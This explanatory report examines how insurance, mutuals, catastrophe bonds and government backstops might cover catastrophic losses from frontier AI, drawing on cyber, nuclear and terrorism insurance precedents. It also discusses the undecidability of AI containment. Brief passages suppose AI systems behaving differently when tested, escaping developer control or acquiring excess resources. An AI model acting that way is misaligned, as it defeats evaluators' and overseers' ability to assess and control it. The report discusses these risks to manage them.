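Cover under the deep mandate would be expensive and hard to find. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects nobody would sell cover above $500 million. He would prefer the frontier developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares a risk none of them wants alone.

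He rejects pure captives because the same optimistic executives would control both the developer and its insurer, and the captive would do nothing about industry-wide problems such as underfunded safety research. If a captive satisfied the law, large companies such as Google and Microsoft would use the ones they already have, and smaller developers would have to pay very high prices or go without cover.

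A mutual with only a few members has some of the same weaknesses. Suppose five developers share losses equally and one causes $2 billion of damage. That developer bears $400 million and the other four bear $1.6 billion. The other four therefore have a strong reason to inspect it, but it has less to lose than if it were uninsured. Trout argues that a mutual would still be independent because no single member would control the board. This is a good answer if one member is reckless, but if all five want to move quickly, they can vote for weak rules. The main check left would then be the financial rating and solvency rules that the mutual has to satisfy.

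The premium might not slow developers down much. At 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, less than 4% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024. Trout considers the premiums affordable for the major developers. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. If he is right, a $200 million premium probably wouldn't change their behaviour either. Under a mandate, the insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, because a developer without it could not legally operate.

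### What went wrong in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest existing test of these ideas, and people disagree about the result. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, says cyber insurers' questionnaires and discounts improved security across the industry, but offers no measurements. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk, despite trying for more than two decades.

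Cyber insurers began with very little data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. State laws did require them to disclose breaches of personal data, so early policies mostly covered those breaches.

Insurers also struggled to tell secure companies from insecure ones. They used long questionnaires about safeguards such as encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The answers often didn't show how a company had set up a safeguard. A company that used multi-factor authentication for every account and one that used it only for email might tick the same box. A technical inspection would have been more accurate, but customers and brokers disliked intrusive checks and could go to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry.

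This removed the reward for better security, since a retailer that halved its expected claims would still pay the same premium.

Insurers didn't know which safeguards to demand either. They should have been able to learn this from their own claims records, but the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept findings out of the record, in case a plaintiff used them in court. A liability insurer saves money if its customer has fewer accidents, but also if nobody can prove the customer was careless. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to use lawyers and symbolic safeguards in similar ways.

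They think most of these problems will be worse for AI. Systems vary more, few insurers have the technical staff to examine them, and experts have not agreed on which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as autonomous vehicle crashes, which are visible and may become common enough for insurers to count.

### Which replies survive

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed to require some safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. This answer is reasonable for deployers, whose logs and settings an insurer could monitor in much the same way, but less convincing for frontier developers. An insurer would need access to their unreleased models and internal safety work. A developer can refuse that access unless the policy or the law requires it, and some systems may behave differently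 when tested. Trout also gives no figures showing that customers suffer fewer attacks when insurers scan their systems.

An insurer that requires safeguards doesn't need to calculate a separate price for each customer. It could, for example, refuse to cover an AI agent without protection against prompt injection. But it still has to know which safeguards work. Multi-factor authentication addresses a familiar problem, stolen passwords, whereas nobody has an equally well-tested safeguard against a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring safeguards can therefore work for some known faults, but not yet for the most extreme ones.

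Trout also points out that a government agency would find AI risk hard to assess. Schwarcz and Wolff agree, which is partly why they favour reporting rules. A regulator can require companies to disclose incidents without first deciding which safeguards are best.

He falls back on the argument that even a crude price can reduce the amount of risky activity. Suppose a developer is considering three products of equal size, with expected profits of $50 million, $15 million and $5 million. Each would cause $10 million of expected harm. An insurer that can measure only size charges $10 million for each. The developer drops the third product, and expected harm falls from $30 million to $20 million.

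This argument holds, with two large qualifications. First, the developer still has no reason to make the remaining products safer. It won't buy a $2 million safeguard that would halve the harm from each, because the premium would stay at $10 million. Second, the crude price may stop the wrong product. Suppose the expected harms are $19 million, $10 million and $1 million. The average is still $10 million, so the premium doesn't change and the developer still drops the third product. Expected harm falls by only $1 million, and the public loses a product whose benefits exceeded its harm.

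The premium also has to be based on a measure of the activity that creates the danger. A premium based on revenue or number of users would reflect almost none of the risk in Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing. To limit that risk, the insurer would have to charge for development itself, perhaps according to the computing power used in training.

### What the record measures

Trout's main evidence from cyber insurance is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. He says insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, and that a lower ratio may be a sign of overcharging. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet the American industry's loss ratio was 32.4%. By his standard, that ratio is better evidence that insurers charged high premiums than that they estimated the risk accurately.

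Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes the rise mostly to the pandemic, which moved office work onto insecure home networks. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so the surge seems to have begun before the pandemic. Some insurers doubled or tripled premiums in response, and loss ratios later recovered.

A healthy loss ratio does not show whether customers became safer. If claims double from $50 million to $100 million and premiums double from $100 million to $200 million, the ratio stays at 50% even though the harm has doubled. The cyber record therefore supports Trout's claim that insurers can price a whole market, but it does not rule out the complaint that they failed to improve security.

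Nuclear insurance offers better evidence. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association, employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. It uses the results to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the federal regulator's findings and with a separate industry safety index. This suggests that premiums varied with plant safety, whereas cyber premiums mostly didn't vary with the insured's actual risk. The correlation doesn't show that the surcharge made operators safer.

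Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. However, premiums include loadings (charges added to the expected losses), so the inferred frequency can be higher than insurers believed. The study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, which may have influenced the premiums it used.

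The Three Mile Island accident happened while American Nuclear Insurers was covering the industry. Afterwards the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A plant must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, according to Trout, who credits insurers with much of the decline.

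Their contribution is hard to separate from the government's. The federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence, and the institute once forced out two executives by leaking damaging information to that regulator. Most American utilities at the time also served separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without helping a direct competitor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

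Trout draws on evidence from several other kinds of insurance:

| Insurance | What researchers measured | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, with monitoring | Safety of drivers who agreed to let insurers monitor them | They became 30% safer | Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer |
| Cars, in general | Traffic deaths as more drivers bought insurance | Strong evidence of moral hazard | Ordinary drivers are very different from AI developers |
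| Small, frequent pollution | Companies' environmental performance | Sometimes worse, at best slightly better | Much of the evidence comes from China |
| Catastrophic pollution | Accidents such as leaks from storage tanks | Insurance appears to reduce harm | Engineers understand tanks much better than AI |
| Workplace injury | American injury rates from 1926 to 1945 | Rates fell by 50% | Technology and working practices changed too |

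The pollution results fit Trout's theory that insurers do more good when accidents are rare and severe. Frontier AI also carries a risk of severe accidents. But insurers can inspect a storage tank using established engineering knowledge, and most of the equivalent knowledge for frontier AI is missing.

### Who supplies the information

The history of data breaches suggests that disclosure laws can create insurance markets. Insurers could cover breaches of personal data before other cyber risks because the law already required companies to report them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that if the United States had required wider reporting of cyberattacks twenty years ago, insurers would know much more today about which defences work.

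California's S.B. 53 could do something similar for AI through its reporting duties. It also protects whistleblowers, which matters to insurers because an employee may know about a danger that the company left off its insurance application. The law will help insurers only to the extent that they can see the reports. Measurements of how often a safeguard fails would also be more useful to them than a description of it.

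Independent audits could supply those measurements, but the assessments under California's SB 813 are voluntary. The most careful developers are probably the most likely to volunteer, while insurers most need information about the others. Insurers could respond by refusing to cover any developer that declines an assessment. When SB 813 was still a proposal, Trout questioned the need for it because companies were already buying and selling cover for ordinary product failures. His doubt does not extend to catastrophic risks, where he thinks the market has failed.

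An audit's usefulness for pricing depends on what the auditor reports. Suppose three developers have expected losses of $5 million, $20 million and $40 million, and the audit passes those below $25 million. If the insurer learns only who passed, it has to charge the first two the same, and the second can't lower its premium by becoming as safe as the first. A numerical result would let the insurer charge the second less as it improved. The insurer also needs to know who chose the auditor, since an auditor that the developer hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient.

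David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested using insurance to strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. According to Hindustan Times, his idea is that an insurer could, in some circumstances, deny directors' and officers' cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the agreement. This insurance protects executives who are sued personally, so losing it could worry them far more than a higher premium paid by the company.

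If a report's existence alone could threaten cover, executives would be safest if nobody wrote one. It would be better to deny cover only when executives received a warning and failed to act within a reasonable time. Even then, the people suing might recover less, because no insurer would pay them. These insurers would also have to do more to prevent misconduct than they have in the past. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, whose research Trout cites, found that insurers often failed to take steps that could have reduced corporate misconduct.

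### Signs that a scheme is failing

The easiest failure to detect is a premium that does not vary with safety. A regulator could compare developers of similar size and see whether those with better test results pay less. The discount also has to be large enough to change what developers do. In the payment example, a $20,000 discount would not persuade a developer to buy a $150,000 safeguard. Similar premiums would be less worrying if the insurer enforced strict conditions instead. The regulator should then ask how often the insurer had refused or suspended cover, because one that has never done either is probably not enforcing much.

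Checklist compliance is harder to spot because the paperwork looks good. Warning signs include audits that everyone passes, safeguards that appear just before a policy renewal, and certified companies that have as many incidents as uncertified ones. Unannounced tests would help, since a company that does much worse on them than on scheduled ones has been preparing for the inspection. Shauhin Talesh, another researcher Trout cites, found that insurers covering employment disputes concentrated on teaching employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to improve the workplace. AI insurance could easily have the same problem, because some developers want a policy mainly to reassure investors and regulators, and a small policy may be enough to do that.

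Concealment can make a failing scheme look successful. Suppose insured developers report 40 near misses one year and 10 the next, after insurers start using such reports to deny cover. If outside researchers find 12 problems in both years, the developers are probably no safer and are just reporting less. Another bad sign is that lawyers run most investigations and the engineers never receive written findings.

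A mutual would not necessarily prevent this. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. Trout sees shared reputation as a reason for companies to police one another, but here it also gave them a reason to keep evidence out of court.

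## Finding capital for losses too large for one insurer

An insurer that inspects its customers and sets the right price still needs enough money to pay the claims. How much it needs depends mainly on whether the losses happen at the same time. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, $20 million covers the claims in about 998 years out of 1,000. If one fault in a shared AI model hits all the firms at once, the insurer owes $1 billion about once a century, and $20 million would pay 2% of the claims.

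Holding more capital is expensive. Suppose investors want an extra 8% a year on capital that a disaster could wipe out, and that premiums cover the first $10 million of claims. With independent losses, the insurer needs another $10 million of capital, which costs $800,000 a year and brings each firm's premium to $10,800. With the shared fault, it needs another $990 million, which costs $79.2 million a year and brings each premium to $89,200. The expected loss per firm is $10,000 in both cases, and many firms would rather keep the risk than pay almost nine times that to insure it.

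### Why a larger pool does not help

Most real portfolios fall between these extremes, but even a small correlation makes a large difference. The standard deviation of the insurer's total yearly loss is:

Standard deviation = L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always happen together). For the 1,000 firms, the standard deviation is $3.1 million if ρ is 0 and $10.4 million if ρ is 0.01.

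Insurers normally reduce this variation by adding customers. If firms' losses are independent, growing from 1,000 customers to a million cuts the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to 1%. If the losses have a correlation of 0.01, the same growth cuts it only from 104% to just under 100%, so an insurer that doubles its AI business would need roughly twice as much capital.

CSIS cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disabled computers at many unrelated organisations at once, as an example of such a loss in ordinary software. RAND identified five ways AI could cause losses to build up across different kinds of insurance.

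Contracts affect which insurers receive the claims. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims, and other developers offer similar terms. A firm that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million to a faulty model could therefore recover at most $200,000 from the developer, and would turn to its own insurer for the rest. If thousands of firms did so in the same week, most of the loss would fall on insurers that had never examined the model.

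Solvency rules may not catch the problem. Suppose a regulator requires insurers to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200. If the shared fault has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer has to hold about $1 billion. If the chance is 0.4%, the insurer has to hold nothing for it, because the disaster falls below the rule's 0.5% cutoff. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell 0.4% from 1%, and the insurer saves a lot of money by choosing the lower figure.

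### The layers above an insurer

Large risks usually need several payers, each responsible for a different range of losses. The table shows a hypothetical arrangement for one frontier developer.

| Payer | Part of the loss it covers | Pays for a $1 billion loss | Pays for a $30 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | First $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Insurer | $100 million to $500 million | $400 million | $400 million |
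| Reinsurers | $500 million to $2 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Developers' mutual | $2 billion to $10 billion | $0 | $8 billion |
| Bond investors | $10 billion to $12 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| State | Everything above $12 billion | $0 | $18 billion |

The insurer pays $400 million whether the loss is $1 billion or $30 billion, so it has a reason to prevent accidents but no financial reason to keep a large one from getting worse. The payers above it do have that reason, so they need to either inspect the developer themselves or make the insurer do it.

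Reinsurers can back more cover than they hold in capital because they combine unrelated risks. A hurricane in Florida doesn't make an earthquake in Japan more likely, so the same capital can back cover for both. But if a reinsurer backs insurers in Texas and Germany that both cover users of one AI model, a fault in that model could lead to claims from both at once.

An AI disaster could also shrink the capital available to pay claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC-led paper, warns that even insurers with no AI customers would lose money on their investments if a disaster caused a market crash. It cites an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index since ChatGPT was released. An insurer could therefore face its largest claims just as the shares it planned to sell to cover them lose much of their value.

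A mutual gives people harmed by one developer a claim on money from the other developers. It adds less protection against a fault or loss of confidence that damages all the developers. Trout and his co-authors expect traditional insurers to contribute expertise to an AI mutual but not most of the money. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. CSIS dismisses a captive as a partition within a company's balance sheet, since it adds no outside capital unless it buys reinsurance.

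### How a catastrophe bond raises money

Catastrophe bonds raise money from pension funds, hedge funds and other investors, who together have far more capital than insurers. Suppose a developer wants $500 million of protection for three years. It sets up a separate legal entity that sells $500 million of bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. If no disaster defined in the bond's terms happens, investors get their $500 million back after three years. If one does, some or all of the money goes towards the losses.

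Investors want to be paid much more than their expected loss. Suppose investors in a $500 million bond have a 2% chance each year of losing everything, so their expected loss is $10 million a year. If the market demands four times that, the developer pays them $40 million a year on top of the safe interest rate. Over three years, they have about a 94% chance of collecting all $120 million and keeping their principal, and about a 6% chance of losing the principal.

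This protection costs 8% of the limit each year, within the 6% to 10% that insurers told Trout they might charge for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. Its main advantage is that the $500 million is already set aside, whereas an insurer could go bankrupt before paying. The drawback is that each dollar of capital can back only one dollar of cover, which is why, according to the AIUC-led paper, bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

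### A bond for AI catastrophes

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, proposes that frontier developers sponsor bonds of this kind. Governments could require the bonds as a condition of a licence, as they require cover for nuclear plants. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would score each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse scores would pay higher rates.

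Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

- **A court award.** This would match the harm fairly accurately, but victims could wait years for the money.
- **A measured event.** This is a parametric trigger, for example an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. It would pay quickly, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
- **Total AI losses across the industry.** This would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with careful ones.

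They suggest combining these, so that a measured event would put the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it.

Reti and Weil's pricing formula adds the expected loss to a multiple of that loss. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of four to six, a developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. (The earlier example gives 8% for a multiple of four because it doesn't add the expected loss to the multiple.) If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

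The safety incentive would be weak at first. If one developer's share of the bonds is $100 million and the index can move its rate between 10% and 14%, the best score saves it $4 million a year compared with the worst. That is less than 0.1% of the more than $5 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024. If the developer's share were $1 billion, the saving would be $40 million, which might pay for some safeguards but probably wouldn't delay an important model. The requirement to disclose safety information and accept outside audits could matter more than the savings.

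The bond's price would also reflect how likely the trigger is but not how much harm follows it, because investors in a $500 million bond lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Reti and Weil say the incentives would also make extinction-level disasters less likely. This could be true only where the same safeguards also prevent smaller disasters, since investors get no extra reward for preventing a disaster that would make all money worthless.

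If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that developers and regulators had underestimated the danger. But investors might refuse because they couldn't understand the trigger or didn't trust the index. The AIUC-led paper, which Weil co-wrote, is more cautious about learning from the price, because developers know far more about the risk than investors do and someone still has to do the costly work of estimating it.

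### Letting developers write the trigger

The AI risk bond is a related design meant for the unpredictable behaviour of current systems. Each developer decides what bad outcome its bond covers, rather than choosing from a standard list, because the designers think nobody can foresee every way an AI system might misbehave. If that outcome occurs, the money goes from escrow straight to victims. Independent auditors rate the developer's safety practices, and investors use the ratings to decide what return they want.

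The designers support the idea with a model of one typical investor. Let p be the chance that the trigger takes all of the investor's money. Let R be what the bond repays per dollar if that doesn't happen, r what a safe asset repays, and a the investor's dislike of risk. In equilibrium, the bond and the safe asset are equally attractive:

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

If a is 1 and the safe asset repays $1.04, the bond has to repay about $1.08 when p is 2% and $1.12 when p is 4%. A developer that cuts p from 4% to 2% therefore pays about four percentage points less. If p is above about 35%, no repayment is high enough to attract this investor.

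The model also implies that disclosure lowers the developer's costs, because investors who are less uncertain worry less about extreme harm. But this assumes that disclosure makes investors more certain without making them more pessimistic. If the information reveals that a system is more dangerous than investors thought, the developer pays more, which gives it a reason not to disclose.

Letting developers choose the trigger creates a more serious problem. A developer could cut its costs by choosing an event that almost never happens, and its victims would almost never get any money. The designers expect investors to demand a higher return for a weak trigger, but their equation implies a lower return for a clear trigger that rarely pays. A narrower trigger lowers p, so investors lose money less often and accept less in return. A regulator would have to set a minimum standard for triggers,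 because investors and developers would both profit from a narrow one.

### When the bond and the loss do not match

Basis risk is the chance that a payout does not match the loss it was meant to cover. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the measured trigger causes a payout in 70% of catastrophes but also in 1% of years without one. Three in ten catastrophes would then bring no payout, and about 41% of payouts would come in years without a catastrophe. A stricter trigger would reduce the mistaken payouts but miss more catastrophes.

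A weather service can measure the wind speed that triggers a hurricane bond, but much of the evidence that an AI bond has been triggered could be in the developer's own logs. The developer might stop collecting data that could prove a fault, or might report a marginal event as a trigger because it needed the money, so an outside body would have to control the measurements.

Investors in AI bonds could also lose money on the bonds and on their shares at the same time. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices in general, which is a large part of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds, but Reti and Weil concede that an AI disaster would probably bring down AI shares too. They suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies.

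That protection could cost more than the bonds earn. Suppose an investor buys $10 million of bonds paying 10% above the safe rate and bets $20 million against technology shares. If a disaster wipes out the bonds and the shares fall by 40%, the bet makes $8 million, which covers most of the loss. But if there is no disaster and the shares rise by 15%, the bet loses $3 million while the bonds earn $1 million above the safe rate. Someone also has to take the other side of the bet, so the loss moves to another investor and stays in the financial system.

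If the same investor bet $40 million against the shares, a disaster would bring in $16 million and cost $10 million, a profit of $6 million. Most investors have no way to cause an AI disaster, but a hacker or a developer's employee might. Such people could already bet against AI shares, so the bonds would not create the danger that someone causes a disaster for profit. A market in contracts that paid whenever an AI trigger was met would increase that danger, because it would reward someone for causing one precisely defined event.

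The sponsor could profit too, if the trigger paid it $500 million and its victims could claim only $50 million. Paying only proven claims would prevent this but bring back the delays that parametric triggers avoid. Bondholders have the opposite interest, since they keep their money if nobody proves the trigger occurred. They would also find it easier to sell a bond that began to look risky than to make the developer safer.

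### Bonds for buildings, not for victims

Investors are much closer to covering damage to AI data centres than harm done by AI. Singh reported in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* (April 2026) that insurers were considering catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion for a single data centre or a group of them. Lenders were pushing for this because insurers alone could not cover projects costing tens of billions. The bonds would mainly cover natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes, so one might pay if a storm destroyed the computers running a model, but not if the model helped someone attack a hospital.

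Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these deals, says in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* that bonds and similar investments might supply up to half the protection for data centres, but not all of it. In the previous year he worked on four or five deals to pass liability risks to investors, and only two reached the market, partly because of uncertainty over extreme losses. That uncertainty would probably be greater for AI liability.

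Adderley also describes a busy market. The first half of 2026 had a record number of catastrophe bond deals, and the market included cyber and liability risks as well as natural disasters, according to Mondaq's *Record H1’26 Cat Bond Issuance Driven By Rising Sponsor Comfort*. Neither account mentions a bond for harm caused by AI, and there is no sign that anyone had issued one by October 2026, though a private deal could have gone unnoticed.

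### The nuclear scheme

Governments have stepped in before when private capital ran short. CSIS recounts that Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after private insurers would not cover nuclear plants at a price the utilities could pay. The act now divides the cost of an accident into layers:

1. Private insurance pays about the first $500 million.
2. The operators of the country's reactors share the next $13 billion or so, which they pay after an accident. The amount changes with inflation and the number of reactors.
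3. Above that, the act caps the industry's liability. Congress undertakes to review the accident and decide what further compensation to provide.

The two sums come from the AIUC-led paper, which describes the top layer as the government's, but the act does not set aside a fund for that layer. After a $100 billion accident, insurers and operators would pay about $13.5 billion, and the remaining $86.5 billion would depend on a political decision. Operators would pay about $130 million into the second layer for each of roughly 100 reactors, and no more for the reactor that caused the accident than for the others.

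The scheme made private cover possible by limiting what insurers and operators could lose. Trout and his co-authors credit it with encouraging insurers to accept more risk and giving utilities the cover they needed to invest. The scheme has also earned the government a modest profit, although no American accident has yet been expensive enough to reach the second layer. Operators do not pay for damage above the cap, so they bear less than the full expected cost of nuclear accidents.

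The act's effect on how carefully operators run their plants is harder to judge. Each operator could have to pay for another's accident, which gives them all a good reason to watch one another. But they set up their inspection institute only after Three Mile Island, so the act alone was not enough to make them do it.

CSIS considers the nuclear scheme narrow because there are few reactors, their locations are known and one federal regulator oversees them. There are also few frontier developers, but thousands of businesses run their models, and the same fault could appear at all of those businesses. If five developers split a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion. The scheme would have to collect that money after a disaster that might have driven away the developers' customers and investors.

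### The terrorism scheme

Insurance can disappear quickly, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers rushed to exclude terrorism, and projects whose loans required that cover stalled. Airlines stopped flying for lack of insurance until the government intervened. Trout and his co-authors put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which $56 billion was direct loss of life and property. They blame public fear for most of the rest, but add that the withdrawal of insurance did not help.

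In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which makes the federal government a reinsurer of terrorism losses. The Treasury secretary must first certify that an attack qualifies. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, plus 20% of the loss above that. The government pays the other 80%, up to a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole scheme. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $700 million loss would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

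Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, though the government can recover some of its costs later through charges on policyholders. Insurers began offering cover again because they no longer faced the whole loss, but their premiums leave out much of the cost of the government's share. The AIUC-led paper calls the scheme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. The nuclear scheme at least makes the industry pay $13.5 billion before the public pays anything.

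British insurers withdrew from terrorism cover too, after bombings in the City of London in 1992 and 1993. The government responded with Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer with state support. Since 2018 Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism, which sets a precedent for extending such a scheme to losses with a digital cause.

### Proposals for an AI backstop

Several people want something similar for AI. Hindustan Times reported that unnamed industry officials have called for the United States government to backstop AI liabilities. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for uses such as health care and self-driving cars. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting the terrorism scheme.

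CSIS makes the most developed of the 2026 proposals. It prefers the nuclear model, with about $500 million of private cover, an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and federal money only for losses above both. CSIS attributes these amounts to the AIUC-led paper, where $500 million is the nuclear industry's first layer and the low tens of billions is an estimate of what private markets can bear. Neither figure is a calculation of what an AI scheme would need. CSIS also recommends licensing organisations to verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research, developed that idea.

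CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but wait for incident data before deciding its details. It says the law should define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It cites as a warning the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They disagreed about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied and did not settle until January 2024.

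The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, think worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market should develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This reply leaves out moral hazard. If developers expect the public to pay for the worst losses, they may spend less on preventing them, which would expose the public to more risk even in years when it pays nothing.

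The strongest answer to this objection is that the public already bears the risk. Trout and his co-authors argue that no government could credibly promise to withhold aid after a disaster. If the government is going to pay anyway, it can at least agree terms beforehand, such as security requirements, disclosure, and contributions from developers, possibly through a fee that rises with the danger. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private tester could produce.

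A separate proposal would cover some AI losses indirectly. The think tank FDD (2026) urged the Treasury to recommend a federal reinsurance scheme for cyber losses, because it considers the terrorism scheme unsuited to them. Like the terrorism scheme, the cyber scheme would limit the government's total liability, recover money for taxpayers afterwards and require insurers to bear part of each loss. It would cover only risks that insurers already cover, so it would presumably not cover attacks that used AI if insurers excluded them.

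China is using state support for a different purpose, which CSIS reports is to speed up the adoption of priority technologies, including AI. In March 2026 four government agencies issued guidelines for insuring these technologies, with a national system of risk reserves and three pilot regions. Public money could speed up adoption without improving safety if companies can get the cover without meeting any safety conditions.

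### Where AI stands now

Anthropic warned investors in the registration statement for its share offering, quoted in National Law Review, that covering a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". It added that it might not be able to buy insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

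Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have little reason to leave a warning out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a finance professor who says that long lists are common. But a company selling shares also has a reason not to exaggerate its uninsured losses, and Anthropic's statement matches what brokers say. Kalinich, of the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for frontier model developers.

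The sums involved show how far apart the available cover and the possible losses are:

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Largest limit on a specialist AI policy |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks |
| $350 million to $500 million | Proposed first issue of AI catastrophe bonds |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| $13.5 billion | First two layers of the American nuclear scheme |
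| Low tens of billions | Largest catastrophe private markets could absorb, under strain |
| Hundreds of billions or more | Direct losses from a "societal-scale" AI disaster |

The estimate for private markets comes from the AIUC-led paper. It is close to Trout's own estimate that a single company could buy at most $20 billion of commercial cover, but Trout led the paper, so the two figures are not independent. Neither means that anyone is offering an AI developer that much. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which is 1.5% of $20 billion.

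The gap between $300 million and the low tens of billions could narrow. The capital exists, but insurers are reluctant to commit it, partly because they can't see what developers are doing or tell how many customers one fault would hit. Audits, incident data and a mutual could help with this. Nick Studer, of the broker Marsh, thinks the shortage is already easing.

Private insurers and investors would not cover losses above the low tens of billions of dollars even if they had better information about the risk. To insure a $100 billion loss with a well-measured 0.1% chance each year, someone would have to keep $100 billion available. At the 8% used earlier, that capital would cost $8 billion a year, while the expected loss would be $100 million a year. The state can pay without holding the money in advance because it can borrow and tax after the disaster, provided it still has a working economy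 to tax.

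## Judging whether a catastrophic risk has a price at all

The $100 billion example assumed that someone had measured the yearly chance of the loss at 0.1%. Nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, and some critics doubt that anybody could. They may call the risk undecidable or unpriceable, but they can mean very different things by this:

- No algorithm can determine whether an AI system will cause harm.
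- Nobody can list the possible catastrophes or defend a probability for each one.
- The largest losses are so large that the average loss is infinite.

A risk can have one of these problems without the others, and they affect an insurer in different ways.

### What no algorithm can decide

The best-known question that is undecidable in the strict sense is the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this for all programs. If one could, somebody could write another program that looked up the prediction about itself and did the opposite. The prediction would then be wrong, so no program can predict correctly in every case.

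Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. Never outputting the letter X is one such behaviour, and never harming anyone would be another if someone could define harm precisely enough.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They suppose that a checker can tell whether any program will harm people. They then construct a program that runs another program, which is cut off from the world and therefore harmless, and then does something harmful. The harm happens only if the other program stops, so anyone with the checker could use it to solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

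The proof sets a very demanding standard. The checker has to work for every program because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Their definition of containment also requires a control system that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run. A cautious system that blocked every program it couldn't show to be harmless would fail this definition but might still keep people safe. Insurers do something similar when they refuse to cover a system they can't assess.

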